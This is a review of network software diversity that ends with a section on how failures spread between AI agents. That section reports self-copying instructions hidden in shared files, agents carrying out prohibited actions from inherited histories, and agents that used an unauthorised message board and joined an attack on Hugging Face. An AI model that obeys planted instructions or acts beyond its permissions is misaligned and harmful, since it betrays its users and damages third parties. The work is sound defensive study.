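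Newell and colleagues also tested networks of randomly scattered points, with nearby points linked. The greedy method stayed close to the optimum and ahead of random placement. The integer program took longest on networks with a moderate number of links. With few links, the program can quickly discard most assignments because they are so poor, and with many links, it soon finds one of many optimal assignments. With the same number of links per router, larger networks scored lower under every method, so a growing network needs more links per router to stay equally resilient.

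### Networks that grow

Adding a router can change the best assignment for the whole network, but an operator may not be able to take working routers offline to replace their software. Newell and colleagues therefore tested a method that leaves the existing routers' variants unchanged and chooses the best variants for the new routers only. If an operator adds four routers and has three variants, there are only 81 combinations to compare.

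The researchers started with 8 of the 20 routers in the cloud network and added the others one, two or four at a time, in 30 different random orders. On average, the expected client connectivity was always at least 95 per cent of what a complete reassignment would have achieved. Adding routers one at a time instead of four at a time never reduced connectivity by more than 1 per cent. The shortfall from complete reassignment was largest at intermediate network sizes and shrank as the network filled up, because with more links, later assignments had more ways to compensate for earlier ones.

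A score that is 95 per cent of what a complete reassignment would achieve can still mean many more disconnected pairs. If a complete reassignment scored 0.98, 95 per cent of that would be 0.931, and the expected share of disconnected pairs would rise from 2 per cent to nearly 7. Operators who need very few disconnections may still have to change the software on existing routers occasionally.

### Services that need only some of their replicas

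Some services run on several replicas, which are copies on different machines that agree on every step, and can continue when some replicas are unavailable. The network doesn't need to connect every pair of clients to keep such a service running. Under one design, called Byzantine fault tolerance, a service with ten replicas can tolerate up to three faulty ones, even if they send false messages. Newell and colleagues allowed for one malicious replica and two that lose their connection, so at least eight of the ten had to stay in contact.

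For this test they added a fourth variant, with a 0.25 probability of compromise, and gave each client four links. The assignment with the highest expected client connectivity, 0.9975, had a 0.997 probability of keeping eight replicas in contact. When they maximised that probability instead, it rose to 0.99925, so the service would stop a quarter as often, but expected client connectivity fell to 0.9806.

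No assignment can exceed 0.99925, the probability that at least one of the four variants survives. Each variant now has to connect only eight of the ten clients, and the two left out can differ between variants. This takes fewer routers per variant, so the 20 routers are enough for four such networks.

The 2015 version adds a test with Paxos, a protocol for replicas that may stop working but never send false messages. Six of the ten replicas are then enough to continue service. With three links per client, the tailored assignment again raised the probability of continued service, from 0.997 to 0.99925, but expected client connectivity fell further, from 0.997 to 0.9675. A technical report by Newell and colleagues describes another variation that gives more weight to important client pairs at the expense of the others.

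### Wrong estimates

Nobody can know the probability that an attacker will break an operating system next year. In the 2015 version, Newell and colleagues examined what happens when the planner's estimates are wrong. They separated two kinds of error. The planner may expect more or less connectivity than the chosen assignment provides, and may choose a worse assignment than they would have with correct estimates.

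They used random networks with 25 routers and five clients, and varied the planner's estimate of the middle variant's probability of compromise, whose true value was 0.15. Both errors were largest when the estimate was too high, which led the planner to favour the weakest variant, whose true probability of compromise was 0.2. An estimate that was too low did little harm, because many client pairs had two routes on different variants anyway. Small mistakes in the estimates caused only small errors of either kind. The planner's overconfidence grew in proportion to the variants' tendency to fail together.

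If the routers running each variant can connect all the clients on their own, as in the best assignment on the cloud network, no other assignment of those variants can do better, whatever the probabilities are. The planner needs to estimate these probabilities mainly when there are too few routers or links for every variant to connect all the clients.

### Planning for both kinds of failure

A defender who faces both link-following worms and failures of whole variants has to consider which is more likely. The ring of six has 15 pairs of hosts. If red and blue alternate, a link-following worm takes one host and leaves ten pairs that can still communicate, while the failure of a whole variant leaves none. With two blocks of three, either event leaves three such pairs. By this measure, the blocks are better only if more than 70 per cent of incidents are failures of a whole variant.

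In denser networks, a planner can often contain a worm and keep the surviving machines connected by using more regions than variants. Caballero and colleagues used one region per implementation, so a worm that spreads along links can take every router with the same software once it enters their region. In the sensor field, each of the four variants ran in 25 separate cells, so such a worm takes only one cell. If all the red sensors fail, the other three quarters stay connected, because the rows of green and yellow cells remain whole and every blue cell touches one of those rows. This works because each cell has neighbours on all sides. In a provider's network with few alternative routes, scattered regions are more likely to cut each other off when they fail.

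Even in the sensor field, the goals conflict again when an attacker has two exploits. If the two variants most likely to share a flaw are placed side by side in rows, a worm that spreads along links can take only one row. But if every sensor running either variant fails, every other row is lost, and the survivors form five strips that are too far apart to communicate. If the same two variants are placed in diagonally opposite cells, the worm could take half the field, but the surviving half would stay connected across the corners if both variants failed.

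## When different products share vulnerabilities: industrial and office networks

Ordinary graph colouring treats any two different variants as equally safe neighbours. Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 would count as two colours, but public records list 421 flaws that affect both. If two linked machines run these systems, a worm that exploits one will often work on the other. A planner who knows which products tend to share flaws can put less closely related products side by side.

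### Degrees of similarity

Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the similarity of variants *x* and *y*. It ranges from 0, if no exploit works on both, to 1, if every exploit does. The planner looks for the assignment with the smallest

total similarity = sum of *s*(*x*, *y*) over all links, where *x* and *y* are the variants at the two ends

Ordinary colouring is the special case in which *s* is 1 for equal variants and 0 for different ones. The sum is then the number of edges that join two machines running the same variant.

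Suppose four hosts form a ring and there are three variants, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.5 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C.

| Variants in order round the ring | Same-variant edges | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 4 | 4.0 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 2.0 |
| A, C, B, C | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, A, C | 0 | 0.4 |

The last three rows are all proper colourings, but their totals differ by a factor of five. Using all three variants is slightly worse here than using only the two least similar ones.

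Sometimes it is better for two neighbours to run the same variant. Suppose a host has one neighbour that runs A and ten that run C. Running B on the host avoids matching any neighbour, but the similarities on its links add up to 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5. Running A matches one neighbour but lowers the sum to 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.

Colour flipping also works with this measure if each host switches to the variant with the lowest total similarity to its neighbours' variants. As before, the switching must eventually stop. The hosts need only their neighbours' reports and a common table of similarities.

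### Measuring similarity from recorded flaws

In *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources*, Li, Feng and Hankin (2018) measured the similarity between products using the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws and the products they affect. For each pair of products, they divided the number of flaws the two share by the number found in at least one of them. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues had already used the database to study overlapping flaws in 11 operating systems.

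The table shows some of the results for flaws reported between 1999 and 2016. The last two columns follow from Li and colleagues' counts.

| Products | Shared flaws | Similarity | Share of the first product's flaws also in the second | Share of the second product's flaws also in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, Windows 7 | 328 | 0.278 | 68% | 32% |
| Windows 8.1, Windows 10 | 421 | 0.697 | 74% | 93% |
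| Ubuntu 14.04, Debian 8.0 | 195 | 0.208 | 32% | 38% |
| Windows 7, Mac OS X 10.5 | 109 | 0.081 | 11% | 26% |
| Internet Explorer 8, Internet Explorer 10 | 240 | 0.386 | 69% | 47% |
| Chrome, Firefox | 15 | 0.005 | 1% | 1% |

Of the 36 pairs of operating systems that Li and colleagues compared, 23 share no recorded flaws, including every pairing of a Windows version with a Linux system such as Ubuntu or Debian. Most of the large overlaps are between versions of one product or between Linux systems. These figures suggest that related products work poorly as separate colours. They give weaker support to Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that a single flaw is likely to affect products from different vendors.

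The similarity figure understates the risk on a link. A worm that reaches a Windows 7 host from a Windows XP host already has an exploit that works on XP. Based on past flaws, the chance that it also works on Windows 7 is 68 per cent, well over twice the similarity of 0.278. In the other direction, the chance is 32 per cent. The similarity can never exceed either figure, because it divides the number of shared flaws by the total for both products, counting shared flaws once, instead of by the total for one product. A measure with a separate value for each direction would describe a worm's spread better.

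The records also miss some overlaps. Li and colleagues cite a 2016 flaw in the HTTP/2 web protocol that the database lists for six browsers, including Internet Explorer and Chrome. Yet their table shows no flaws shared between Chrome and Internet Explorer 8 or 10. The database entry names Internet Explorer without a version number, so a search for a specific version probably missed it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many entries are incomplete or differ in detail. A recorded similarity of zero is therefore weak evidence that two products share no flaws. The browser table also contains errors, such as listing 492 flaws in total for SeaMonkey but 683 that it shares with Firefox.

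### Several programs on each host

Most hosts run several programs that a worm could attack. Li and colleagues give each host a list of services, such as an operating system, a browser and a database, and choose a product for each service. For each pair of linked hosts, they add up the similarities between the products that provide the same service.

The method also assigns a penalty to the combination of products on each host. The planner can rule out a combination by making its penalty infinite, so that it cannot be part of the best assignment. Such a rule can apply to one host or to all of them, for example to keep Internet Explorer off Linux machines.

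Finding the assignment with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, so Li and colleagues use an approximate method called sequential tree-reweighted message passing. On a network without loops, a program can find the best assignment by working inwards from the ends. For each link, it calculates the lowest cost on one side for every product that the host on the other side might run. This does not work directly on a network with loops, so the method covers the network with overlapping trees, which have no loops. It then repeatedly adjusts how it divides the costs among the trees so that their solutions agree as far as possible. Li and colleagues call the results optimal, but the method is not guaranteed to find the best assignment for every network.

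On an ordinary desktop computer, the method took 7.3 seconds for 10,000 hosts with three links and three services each. In another test, with 6,000 hosts, 40 links per host and 30 services, it took about three minutes. Li and colleagues count 240,000 links in that network, which seems to include each link twice. For these large networks, they report running times but not how close the assignments came to the best possible.

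Adding up the similarities between two hosts' services can hide a weak link. Suppose two linked hosts run the same operating system and unrelated browsers, so their similarities add up to 1 + 0 = 1. Two other linked hosts have a similarity of 0.5 for each service, which also adds up to 1. An attacker with one exploit for the operating system and another for the browser is certain to cross the first link, but has a 75 per cent chance of crossing the second if the two exploits succeed independently.

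### A control network modelled on Stuxnet's route

Li and colleagues tested the method on a case inspired by Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems. Stuxnet used four zero-day flaws, for which no fix existed at the time, and by September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 hosts. The test network has 29 hosts, ranging from office machines and outside vendors' computers to the servers that control industrial equipment, with firewalls between the zones. The hosts closest to the equipment run old software that the planner cannot change. Some others must run particular products, such as Siemens's WinCC control software, which runs only on Windows.

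In the first test, an attacker with one exploit for each service starts at an office machine and tries to reach a control server. The middle column below shows Li and colleagues' results converted to successful attacks per 10,000. These numbers depend on a nominal 8 per cent success rate for a newly used exploit, so the ratios between rows are more informative than the numbers themselves. The last column shows the average number of time steps the attacker needed in a separate simulation with the same starting point.

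| Assignment | Successful attacks per 10,000 | Average time to reach the server |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total similarity | 9 | 37.6 |
| Same, with fixed products on four hosts | 15 | 16.8 |
| Same, with Internet Explorer barred from Linux as well | 15 | 15.8 |
| Random | 27 | not reported |
| Same products wherever possible | 105 | 12.7 |

Random placement removes about three quarters of the risk of uniform software, and planning without restrictions removes about two thirds of what remains. But the unrestricted plan is impractical because it ignores the products that company policy requires on four hosts. Even with those products fixed, the plan put Internet Explorer 10 on a Linux machine, a combination Microsoft never offered. When the plan must also exclude incompatible products, it reduces risk by less than half compared with random placement. Li and colleagues tested only one random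 assignment, so the usual advantage of planning could be larger or smaller.

The time results vary more. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of five starting points. With the unrestricted plan, the attacker took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as with uniform software, depending on the starting point. The plan with both restrictions still more than doubled the time from two starting points on the client and remote networks. It made almost no difference from another office machine, where the attacker took 14.5 steps, compared with 14.3 for uniform software. The attacker was slightly faster from a vendor's computer, taking 14.7 steps, compared with 15.9 for uniform software.

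The restrictions forced some linked hosts to run the same product. In the time simulation, the attacker always used the exploit most likely to succeed, so one such link could provide a fast route even if most other links joined dissimilar products. Because total similarity depends on all links equally, it can be low even when such a route exists. A planner who wants to protect a particular server should therefore check the easiest route to it as well as the total.

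Having more products to choose from helps to compensate for restrictions. In an artificial network of 30 hosts, increasing the choice from three to seven products per service reduced the probability of reaching the target to about an eighth. In a similar network, 15 restrictions chosen to conflict with the best plan nearly doubled that probability.

### One flaw can open every link

If similarity is the probability that one exploit works at both ends of a link, total similarity is the expected number of links the worm can cross. Like a count of same-variant edges, it doesn't measure how large an outbreak can become. This weakness is more serious when different products share vulnerabilities, because a shared flaw affects every link between the two products at once.

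Li and colleagues give an example of eight hosts that run two products with a similarity of 0.5. They put the worm's chance of reaching its target at about 0.125, or 0.5 cubed, which assumes that each crossing from one product to the other succeeds or fails independently. But an exploit that works on the second product at the first crossing will work at every later one, so the worm's chance of reaching the target is 0.5.

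The difference can change which assignment is best. Suppose 1,200 hosts form a ring, the three variants have the similarities from the earlier example, and no exploit works on all three. Alternating A and C gives the lowest total similarity, 120, while repeating A, C, B gives 320.

When A and C alternate, nine worms in ten stop at the first host and the tenth infects all 1,200, so the average outbreak is about 121 hosts. With the repeating pattern, an exploit that works on two variants infects only two hosts, because hosts running the third variant sit on both sides of them, and the average outbreak is about 1.5 hosts. The alternating assignment is therefore far more dangerous, even though its total similarity is lower.

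This advantage depends on the third variant, B, not sharing the flaws that A and C have in common. If B shared all of them, one worm in ten would again infect the whole ring. The HTTP/2 flaw in six browsers shows that a flaw can affect more than two products, but a table of similarities between pairs does not show how often this happens. For each flaw recorded in the database, a planner could mark all the hosts that run an affected product and measure the connected groups they form. The best assignment would have the smallest groups on average, or in the worst case. This calculation takes longer than adding up similarities, but it needs no further data.

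The same problem arises with slower worms. Temizkan, Park and Saydam (2017), in *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, developed an optimization model for distributing software products that share flaws. They tested the resulting strategies in simulations of the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, from which they calculated the epidemic threshold. Their work included shared flaws a year before Li and colleagues published what they describe as the first attempt to include similarity when looking for the best placement.

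A simple way to include similarity in the threshold is to multiply the infection rate on each link by the similarity of the products at its two ends. In the ring of four, the threshold is then 0.5 for a monoculture, 1 with A and B alternating, and 5 with A and C alternating. These values average over many possible worms. A worm whose exploit works on both A and C has a threshold of 0.5, as in the monoculture, while one whose exploit works on only one of them cannot spread. A high average threshold therefore means that few worms will spread, but those few may spread as easily as if every host ran the same software.

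### Past flaws as a guide to the next exploit

A planner needs to know which products the next exploit will affect, but the database lists only flaws already found and reported. In *Scalable Approach to Enhancing ICS Resilience by Network Diversity*, Li, Feng and Hankin (2020) explicitly assume that past overlap in vulnerabilities is a good predictor of overlap in future zero-day attacks. They call this the best method available but do not test the assumption.

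A straightforward test would be to calculate similarities from the flaws reported up to 2010 and check whether the most similar pairs also shared the most flaws between 2011 and 2016. Li and colleagues combined all the years from 1999 to 2016, so their figures cannot be used for this test.

The broad pattern will probably last, because the common code behind most shared flaws often remains in use for years. The next flaw in Windows 8.1 is therefore much more likely to affect Windows 10 than Debian. Small differences in similarity are less reliable. For example, Chrome's recorded similarity is 0.005 with Firefox and 0.009 with Safari, but these values come from only 15 and 21 shared flaws, respectively.

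Products from different periods are also hard to compare. Windows XP and Windows 10 share no recorded flaws, but Windows 10 appeared in 2015, after Microsoft had ended general support for XP. If few people checked new flaws against XP, the lack of recorded overlap may reflect missing tests more than different code. Old code that remains in both systems could still contain a flaw that nobody has found.

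An attacker who wants a worm to spread widely has reason to look for a flaw that affects many products. The similarity figures don't account for this, because they treat every recorded flaw as equally likely to be the next one a worm exploits. They may therefore understate the danger, even if future flaws are shared between products as often as past ones were.

### Attackers with several exploits

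If two variants share a flaw, an attacker with one exploit for it can infect the same hosts as an attacker with a separate exploit for each variant. A proper colouring provides much less protection in either case.

In the earlier random network of 10,000 hosts with three variants, an attacker with two exploits can infect up to about 6,100 hosts under random placement and about 5,300 under a proper colouring. These are the same groups that would stay connected if the third variant failed.

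More variants can restore the protection. Suppose the average host has *c* links, there are *k* equally common variants, and the attacker can exploit *j* of them. Under random placement, a host has *jc*/*k* vulnerable neighbours on average. In a typical proper colouring, a vulnerable host has an average of (*j* − 1)*c*/(*k* − 1), because none of its neighbours runs the same variant. Under either placement, large islands appear when the average exceeds one. The table shows how many variants are needed to prevent them in a random network with four links per host.

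| Exploits | Variants needed with random placement | Variants needed with a proper colouring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 |

Planning reduces the number of variants needed by two or three in each row, but that number still rises by about four for each additional exploit. A defender who relies on separately written products will soon run out of them.

In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues simulated attackers with different numbers of exploits on an office network of 2,003 computers. Their model includes applications, the libraries they use, and operating systems. Each program can have ten or more separately written implementations, each with a fixed probability, usually 0.2, of containing a flaw. The study compares different numbers of implementations and different layers of software, but not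 different placements. Planned placement could do little in this network because every e-mail client can contact every other.

When the attacker had an exploit for every flaw, ten implementations gave almost the same average damage as one. With a single implementation, there is a 20 per cent chance that every copy of the program is vulnerable. With ten, about two are vulnerable on average, so a fifth of the copies are at risk, and the result is more predictable. Damage with ten also rose gradually as the attacker gained exploits, whereas with one it rose in sudden jumps.

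If the attacker has a fixed number of exploits, additional implementations help only once there are more flaws than exploits. In one test, the attacker had two exploits for each program. Using up to ten implementations did not significantly reduce the damage, because they contained only about two flaws in total. Damage fell with more than ten, but the gains became smaller beyond about 60. Most colouring proposals use three to ten variants, too few to have made a significant difference in this test.

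Chen and colleagues also varied how often flaws overlap. By their measure, ten flawed implementations that can all be broken with just five exploits between them have a correlation of 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Correlation made no difference against an attacker who already had every exploit. Against weaker attackers, a correlation of 0.5 led to substantially more damage than independent flaws did. The paper concludes that assuming independence does not lead researchers to overestimate protection, measured by the share of compromised programs, but this holds only for the attacker with every exploit.

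The quality of the software can matter more than the number of implementations. When half the computers switched from an operating system with a 0.2 probability of a flaw to one with a 0.4 probability, the share of compromised applications rose from 37 to 45 per cent. But adding the weakest variant improved the result in Newell and colleagues' router network. The results differ because the two studies measure different things. A weak additional variant can keep some clients connected when the better variants fail, but it also increases the average number of compromised machines.

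Diversity in all three layers reduced the share of compromised applications by 39 per cent compared with a monoculture, and diversity in operating systems alone did more than diversity in applications or libraries. But most of the 39 per cent reduction came from better software. Chen and colleagues gave the diverse implementations half the monoculture's probability of a flaw, and they assumed an attacker with every exploit. They had already found that diversity alone makes almost no difference to the average damage from such an attacker.

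### Changing the assignment over time

An attacker who collects exploits needs time to use them, so a defender might keep changing which host runs which variant. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) compared several ways of doing this in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*. They built a contact network from the links between 6,325 users of the social media services Twitter and Friendfeed, and averaged the results of 500 simulations for each experiment.

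One strategy keeps the first assignment throughout. Another changes variants at regular intervals, a third changes them when a detector reports an attack, and a fourth does both. For the first assignment, Chen, Cam and Xu tried random placement, colour flipping, and a method that prioritises hosts with many links.

Changing variants after detecting an attack slowed the attacker most, and the initial assignment of variants affected how well this worked. Regular changes improved security only if they were frequent and covered much of the network, which made them expensive. Using more implementations also slowed the attacker, especially when the defender changed variants in response to attacks. The researchers warn that these findings may not hold outside the settings they tested.

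Regularly changing the software variant on each host can help a worm spread if the changes do not remove it. Suppose red and blue alternate around a ring of six hosts, and a worm with an exploit for red infects one of them. The defender then swaps the two variants on every host. If the attacker keeps control of the infected host, its two neighbours now run red and the worm infects them. After two more swaps, it has infected the remaining three hosts. If each change installs clean software and removes the attacker, the first swap ends the outbreak. A defender should change variants only as part of a full clean-up.

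Changing software in response to attacks does well in the simulations partly because of their assumptions. They allow for missed attacks and false alarms, but the attacker can never compromise the detector. They also assume that every flaw needs its own exploit, so switching to another implementation never leaves the same flaw in place. In a real network, a defender who responds to an attack on Windows 8.1 by installing Windows 10 may gain very little if both versions share the flaw.

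## How failures spread between AI agents, and whether a change of model stops them

A worm written for Windows cannot run on Linux, because its exploit depends on details of the program it attacks. A harmful message to an AI agent does not depend on such details, because it is text and every language model can read it. If two agents that exchange messages run different models, the second may still act on a message that misled the first, though perhaps with a different probability. Graph colouring, which here means giving neighbouring agents different models, can protect the network only if that probability falls steeply when the model changes.

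### What passes between agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as file storage or e-mail, and often to a memory that lasts between tasks. Another agent can pass it malicious instructions, an unsafe plan already under way, a false claim, or a biased judgement of its work.

Malicious instructions most closely resemble a worm when they also tell the agent that reads them to pass them on. Two studies from 2024 demonstrated this with the models of the time. In "Agent Smith", an adversarial image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs (described in Wu, Ying and colleagues, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). "Prompt Infection" did the same with text. More recently, according to *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026), OpenAI reported that self-copying instructions emerged during adversarial training of its models, though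 it saw no effect outside simulated tools.

False claims and biased judgements can spread between agents without an attacker. One agent makes a mistake, a second relies on it, and a third then sees two agents agreeing.

The contact network has a link wherever one agent reads what another has written, including in shared documents. Some links are accidental, and a planner who maps only the intended ones would miss them. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which each agent is supposed to work separately. In one set-up, two containers, which are meant to isolate the programs inside them, were on the same default network, and the researchers passed three test messages from one to the other.

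In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may have found the board independently or through something in their common inputs. Copies of one model may make the same choice without any contact, so a failure that appears in many agents at once may look like an epidemic without having spread between them.

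### Adoption as a probability

A worm with one exploit either can or cannot cross a given link, whereas text spreads across a link with some probability. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim this way. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. In each round, every neighbour that holds the claim and sends messages to the agent passes it on with probability β. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ.

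If three neighbours hold the claim and each has a probability β = 0.37 of passing it to the agent in a given round, the agent adopts it in the first round with probability 1 − 0.63³ = 0.75. Switching to a model that halves β lowers that probability to 0.46. Even then, if the neighbours keep repeating the claim, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of adopting it within five rounds. A moderately more resistant model therefore mostly delays the error.

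A rare error spreads at first if βλ is greater than δ, where λ is again the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. This is the same epidemic threshold as for worms. Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the spread observed on four network shapes. β ranged from 0.37 in a decentralised network to 0.92 in a layered one, while δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it. If β were 0.37, δ 0.025 and λ only 1, a change of model would have to reduce β about fifteenfold for errors to die out.

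The threshold is an incomplete guide, because an error can travel to the end of a strictly one-way chain even though λ is zero there. The fitted values describe network shapes, not how β changes from one model to another.

Changing models helps only if a message that works on one model can fail on another. An experiment can show that every model is susceptible to some message without showing that the same message works on several models. Suppose two models each adopt 80 per cent of the malicious messages written specifically for them. Alternating the models stops every message at the first agent if none of the messages works on both models, but achieves nothing if all of them do.

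### Malicious instructions in shared documents

*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* tested whether instructions hidden in one file could spread between assistants that never communicate directly. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people who exchanged files. Each person had an assistant with a private memory and asked it to read, write and edit the files. An assistant that read the infected file might store the instructions in its memory and later copy them into another file, which another person's assistant would read. The researchers ran each setting twice with each of four models.

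| Model used by every assistant | Adoption after reading an infected file | Average share of assistants reached | Runs in which the instructions reached a fourth assistant in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% |

The model affects the spread both when an assistant reads and when it writes. Assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the planted instructions in more than two thirds of exposures, yet the instructions reached little more than a third of the assistants. The main reason is that infected assistants did not always copy the planted content into the files they wrote. Those running GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi-K2.6 copied it about half as often, which meant fewer infected files and so fewer exposures. A model that often adopts instructions but seldom repeats them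 can therefore slow an outbreak.

Changing the model does not necessarily stop a failure from spreading. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start, their instructions reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants even with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90 to 100 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, much like the hubs in an e-mail network.

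These results show that all four models are susceptible, but not that a single message can spread from one model to another. Every assistant in a network ran the same model, and the researchers tuned the wording separately for each model. A network that alternates GPT-5.6 Luna with Kimi-K2.6 might stop both versions of the message or neither.

The tuning does show that some models take more effort to attack. GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs before the researchers had a text that spread reliably enough to test. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the text was reaching a second assistant in about 20 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had been similarly resistant at a comparable stage, so the researchers do not treat Grok 4.6 as immune.

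Replacing the model after an outbreak may not help much either, because the instructions are in the assistant's memory and in files, and a new model that takes over the same memory will read them. The defender has to clear the memory and also clean any infected files still in use. In one of the larger runs, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and was the source of 22 of the 30 infections. Changing the variant on an infected host likewise helps only if it also removes the worm.

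Some defences work regardless of the model. In the main tests, the attack relied on assistants sending files to an outside service, controlled by the attacker, that restored the full text of the instructions. A list of permitted destinations would block that route. A filter that checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user caught every infected memory, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

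### One unsafe plan, several models

Wu and colleagues gave the same content to different models. They used a Qwen model, modified to weaken its safeguards, to produce 20 work histories in which an agent is about to take a prohibited action. The tasks ranged from software releases to medical communication. They then presented each history to another model as its own earlier work and told it to continue. For comparison, each model also received a legitimate version of the task and a direct request for the harmful action. The table shows how often each model carried out the action, with one run per case.

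| Receiving model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Models that almost never took the prohibited action on a legitimate task often took it when the history made it look like the next step in their own work. A model's good record alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a network.

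The percentages also imply that many histories worked on more than one model. Qwen acted on 19 of the 20 and DeepSeek on 17, so at least 16 worked on both. The similarity measure from the previous section can be applied to histories instead of software flaws. Its value for Qwen and DeepSeek is between 0.8 and 0.89, higher than the 0.697 for Windows 8.1 and Windows 10. For DeepSeek and GLM 5.3, it is between 0.4 and 0.65.

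These similarities are rough. A model's response varies from run to run, so a history that worked once might fail the next time. Contagion explains little of the high figure for Qwen, because it carried out 90 per cent of the harmful requests when asked directly. The results for the other three models are better evidence that a plan can spread from one model to another. The plan came from a Qwen model, and inheriting the history raised the rate at which these three carried out harmful requests by 30 to 45 percentage points.

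Which model is more susceptible can depend on the message. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more susceptible than GLM 5.3 Flash to the complete histories, but when the researchers cut the histories to about half their length, GLM carried out the harmful action in 4 of 20 cases and DeepSeek in none. A defender therefore cannot assume that the model that is safest against one kind of message will resist every other kind. All six harmful outcomes that GLM produced with shortened histories came from the 22 cases that still contained a complete tool action. DeepSeek's lack of harmful actions with shortened histories does not show that it recognised the danger, because it completed none of those tasks safely and ran out of time in 22 of the 60 attempts.

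The experiment covers a single handover, so it does not measure whether a recipient would pass the plan on to a third agent. A message from another agent may also influence the recipient less than a history that appears to be the recipient's own.

### False claims in a mixed team

Mixing models within a team does not by itself keep false claims from spreading. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) combined GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max in a team of six agents and gave them 1,317 factual questions. Over five rounds, the agents saw their neighbours' answers and revised their own. Jamshidi repeated each configuration 100 times. Without an attack, the proportion of false claims fell slightly from the first round to the last. It rose when an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the fact-checking.

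The table shows the results under attack. The reproduction number is the average sum of adoption probabilities over an agent's incoming links. Cascade size appears to be the number of agents a false claim reached.

| Network | Reproduction number | Cascade size | Cascade size with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| With hubs | 1.21 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

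In the network with hubs, a false claim reached nearly the whole team even though the agents used a mixture of models. The defence gave less weight to agents with a record of false claims, checked claims against an outside source and disconnected the least reliable agents. Arranging the agents in a ring reduced the cascade about as much as adding this defence to the fully connected network.

These figures all come from mixed teams, so they cannot show how much the mixture helped. A team of six copies of one model might have done worse, or about the same. The figures are also not broken down by which models each link connected, so it is unclear whether claims passed more easily between two agents running the same model.

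The reproduction numbers suggest that an agent is less likely to be persuaded by any one neighbour when it has more of them. In the fully connected network, each agent has five incoming links, and the average adoption probability is about 0.23 per link. In the ring, where each agent has at most two incoming links, the probability is at least 0.43. The β values fitted by Xie and colleagues show a similar pattern and are lowest in the decentralised network. Agents with many contacts probably see more competing answers. If so, tests on pairs of models will overestimate how often one model persuades another in a larger group.

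### Biased judgements

Agents can also influence each other by judging each other's work. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, studied three agents that could each answer in five ways, such as step by step or by analogy. In each round, an agent gave two answers, another agent chose the better one, and the first agent became more likely to use the winning approach. Liu measured how much the agent's mix of approaches had changed after 20 rounds and called this the contagion coefficient, where 0.2 means a change of 20 per cent.

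One set-up used three copies of DeepSeek-chat with different instructions on how to judge, and the other combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The coefficient averaged about 0.20 for the identical models and 0.15 for the mixed ones. Liu then put the coefficients into a matrix and calculated its largest eigenvalue, which averaged 1.391 for the identical models and 1.296 for the mixed ones over four runs each. Liu interprets any value clearly above 1 as amplification.

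This would mean biases grow in both kinds of team, and slightly more among identical agents. But the matrix has a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so any positive influence between agents pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Liu acknowledges that this makes the test "nearly tautological" and suggests removing the ones. The eigenvalues are then 0.391 and 0.296, both below the usual epidemic threshold of 1, which means the influence fades. Liu still says the distinction between amplification and damping survives the correction.

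Liu also replaced the mixed team's judges with coin flips. The average coefficient was then 0.169, slightly higher than the 0.149 with real judges, so the experiment cannot show that preferences spread between different models at all. For identical models, real judges had more effect than coin flips (0.202 compared with 0.134), but with only six pairs the difference was not statistically significant. Liu argues that the matrix of coefficients as a whole still separates real judges from random ones, because the matrix for random judges has an eigenvalue of about 1.19. But coefficients that average 0.169 would normally give an eigenvalue near 1.34, above the value for the mixed team with real judges.

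The bias weakened when identical agents judged each other in a chain, but because of the chain rather than the models. Liu multiplies the coefficients along the chain, which leaves about 1.3 per cent of the original influence after three steps. The mixed team's coefficients are all below 0.2, so three steps would leave less than 1 per cent.

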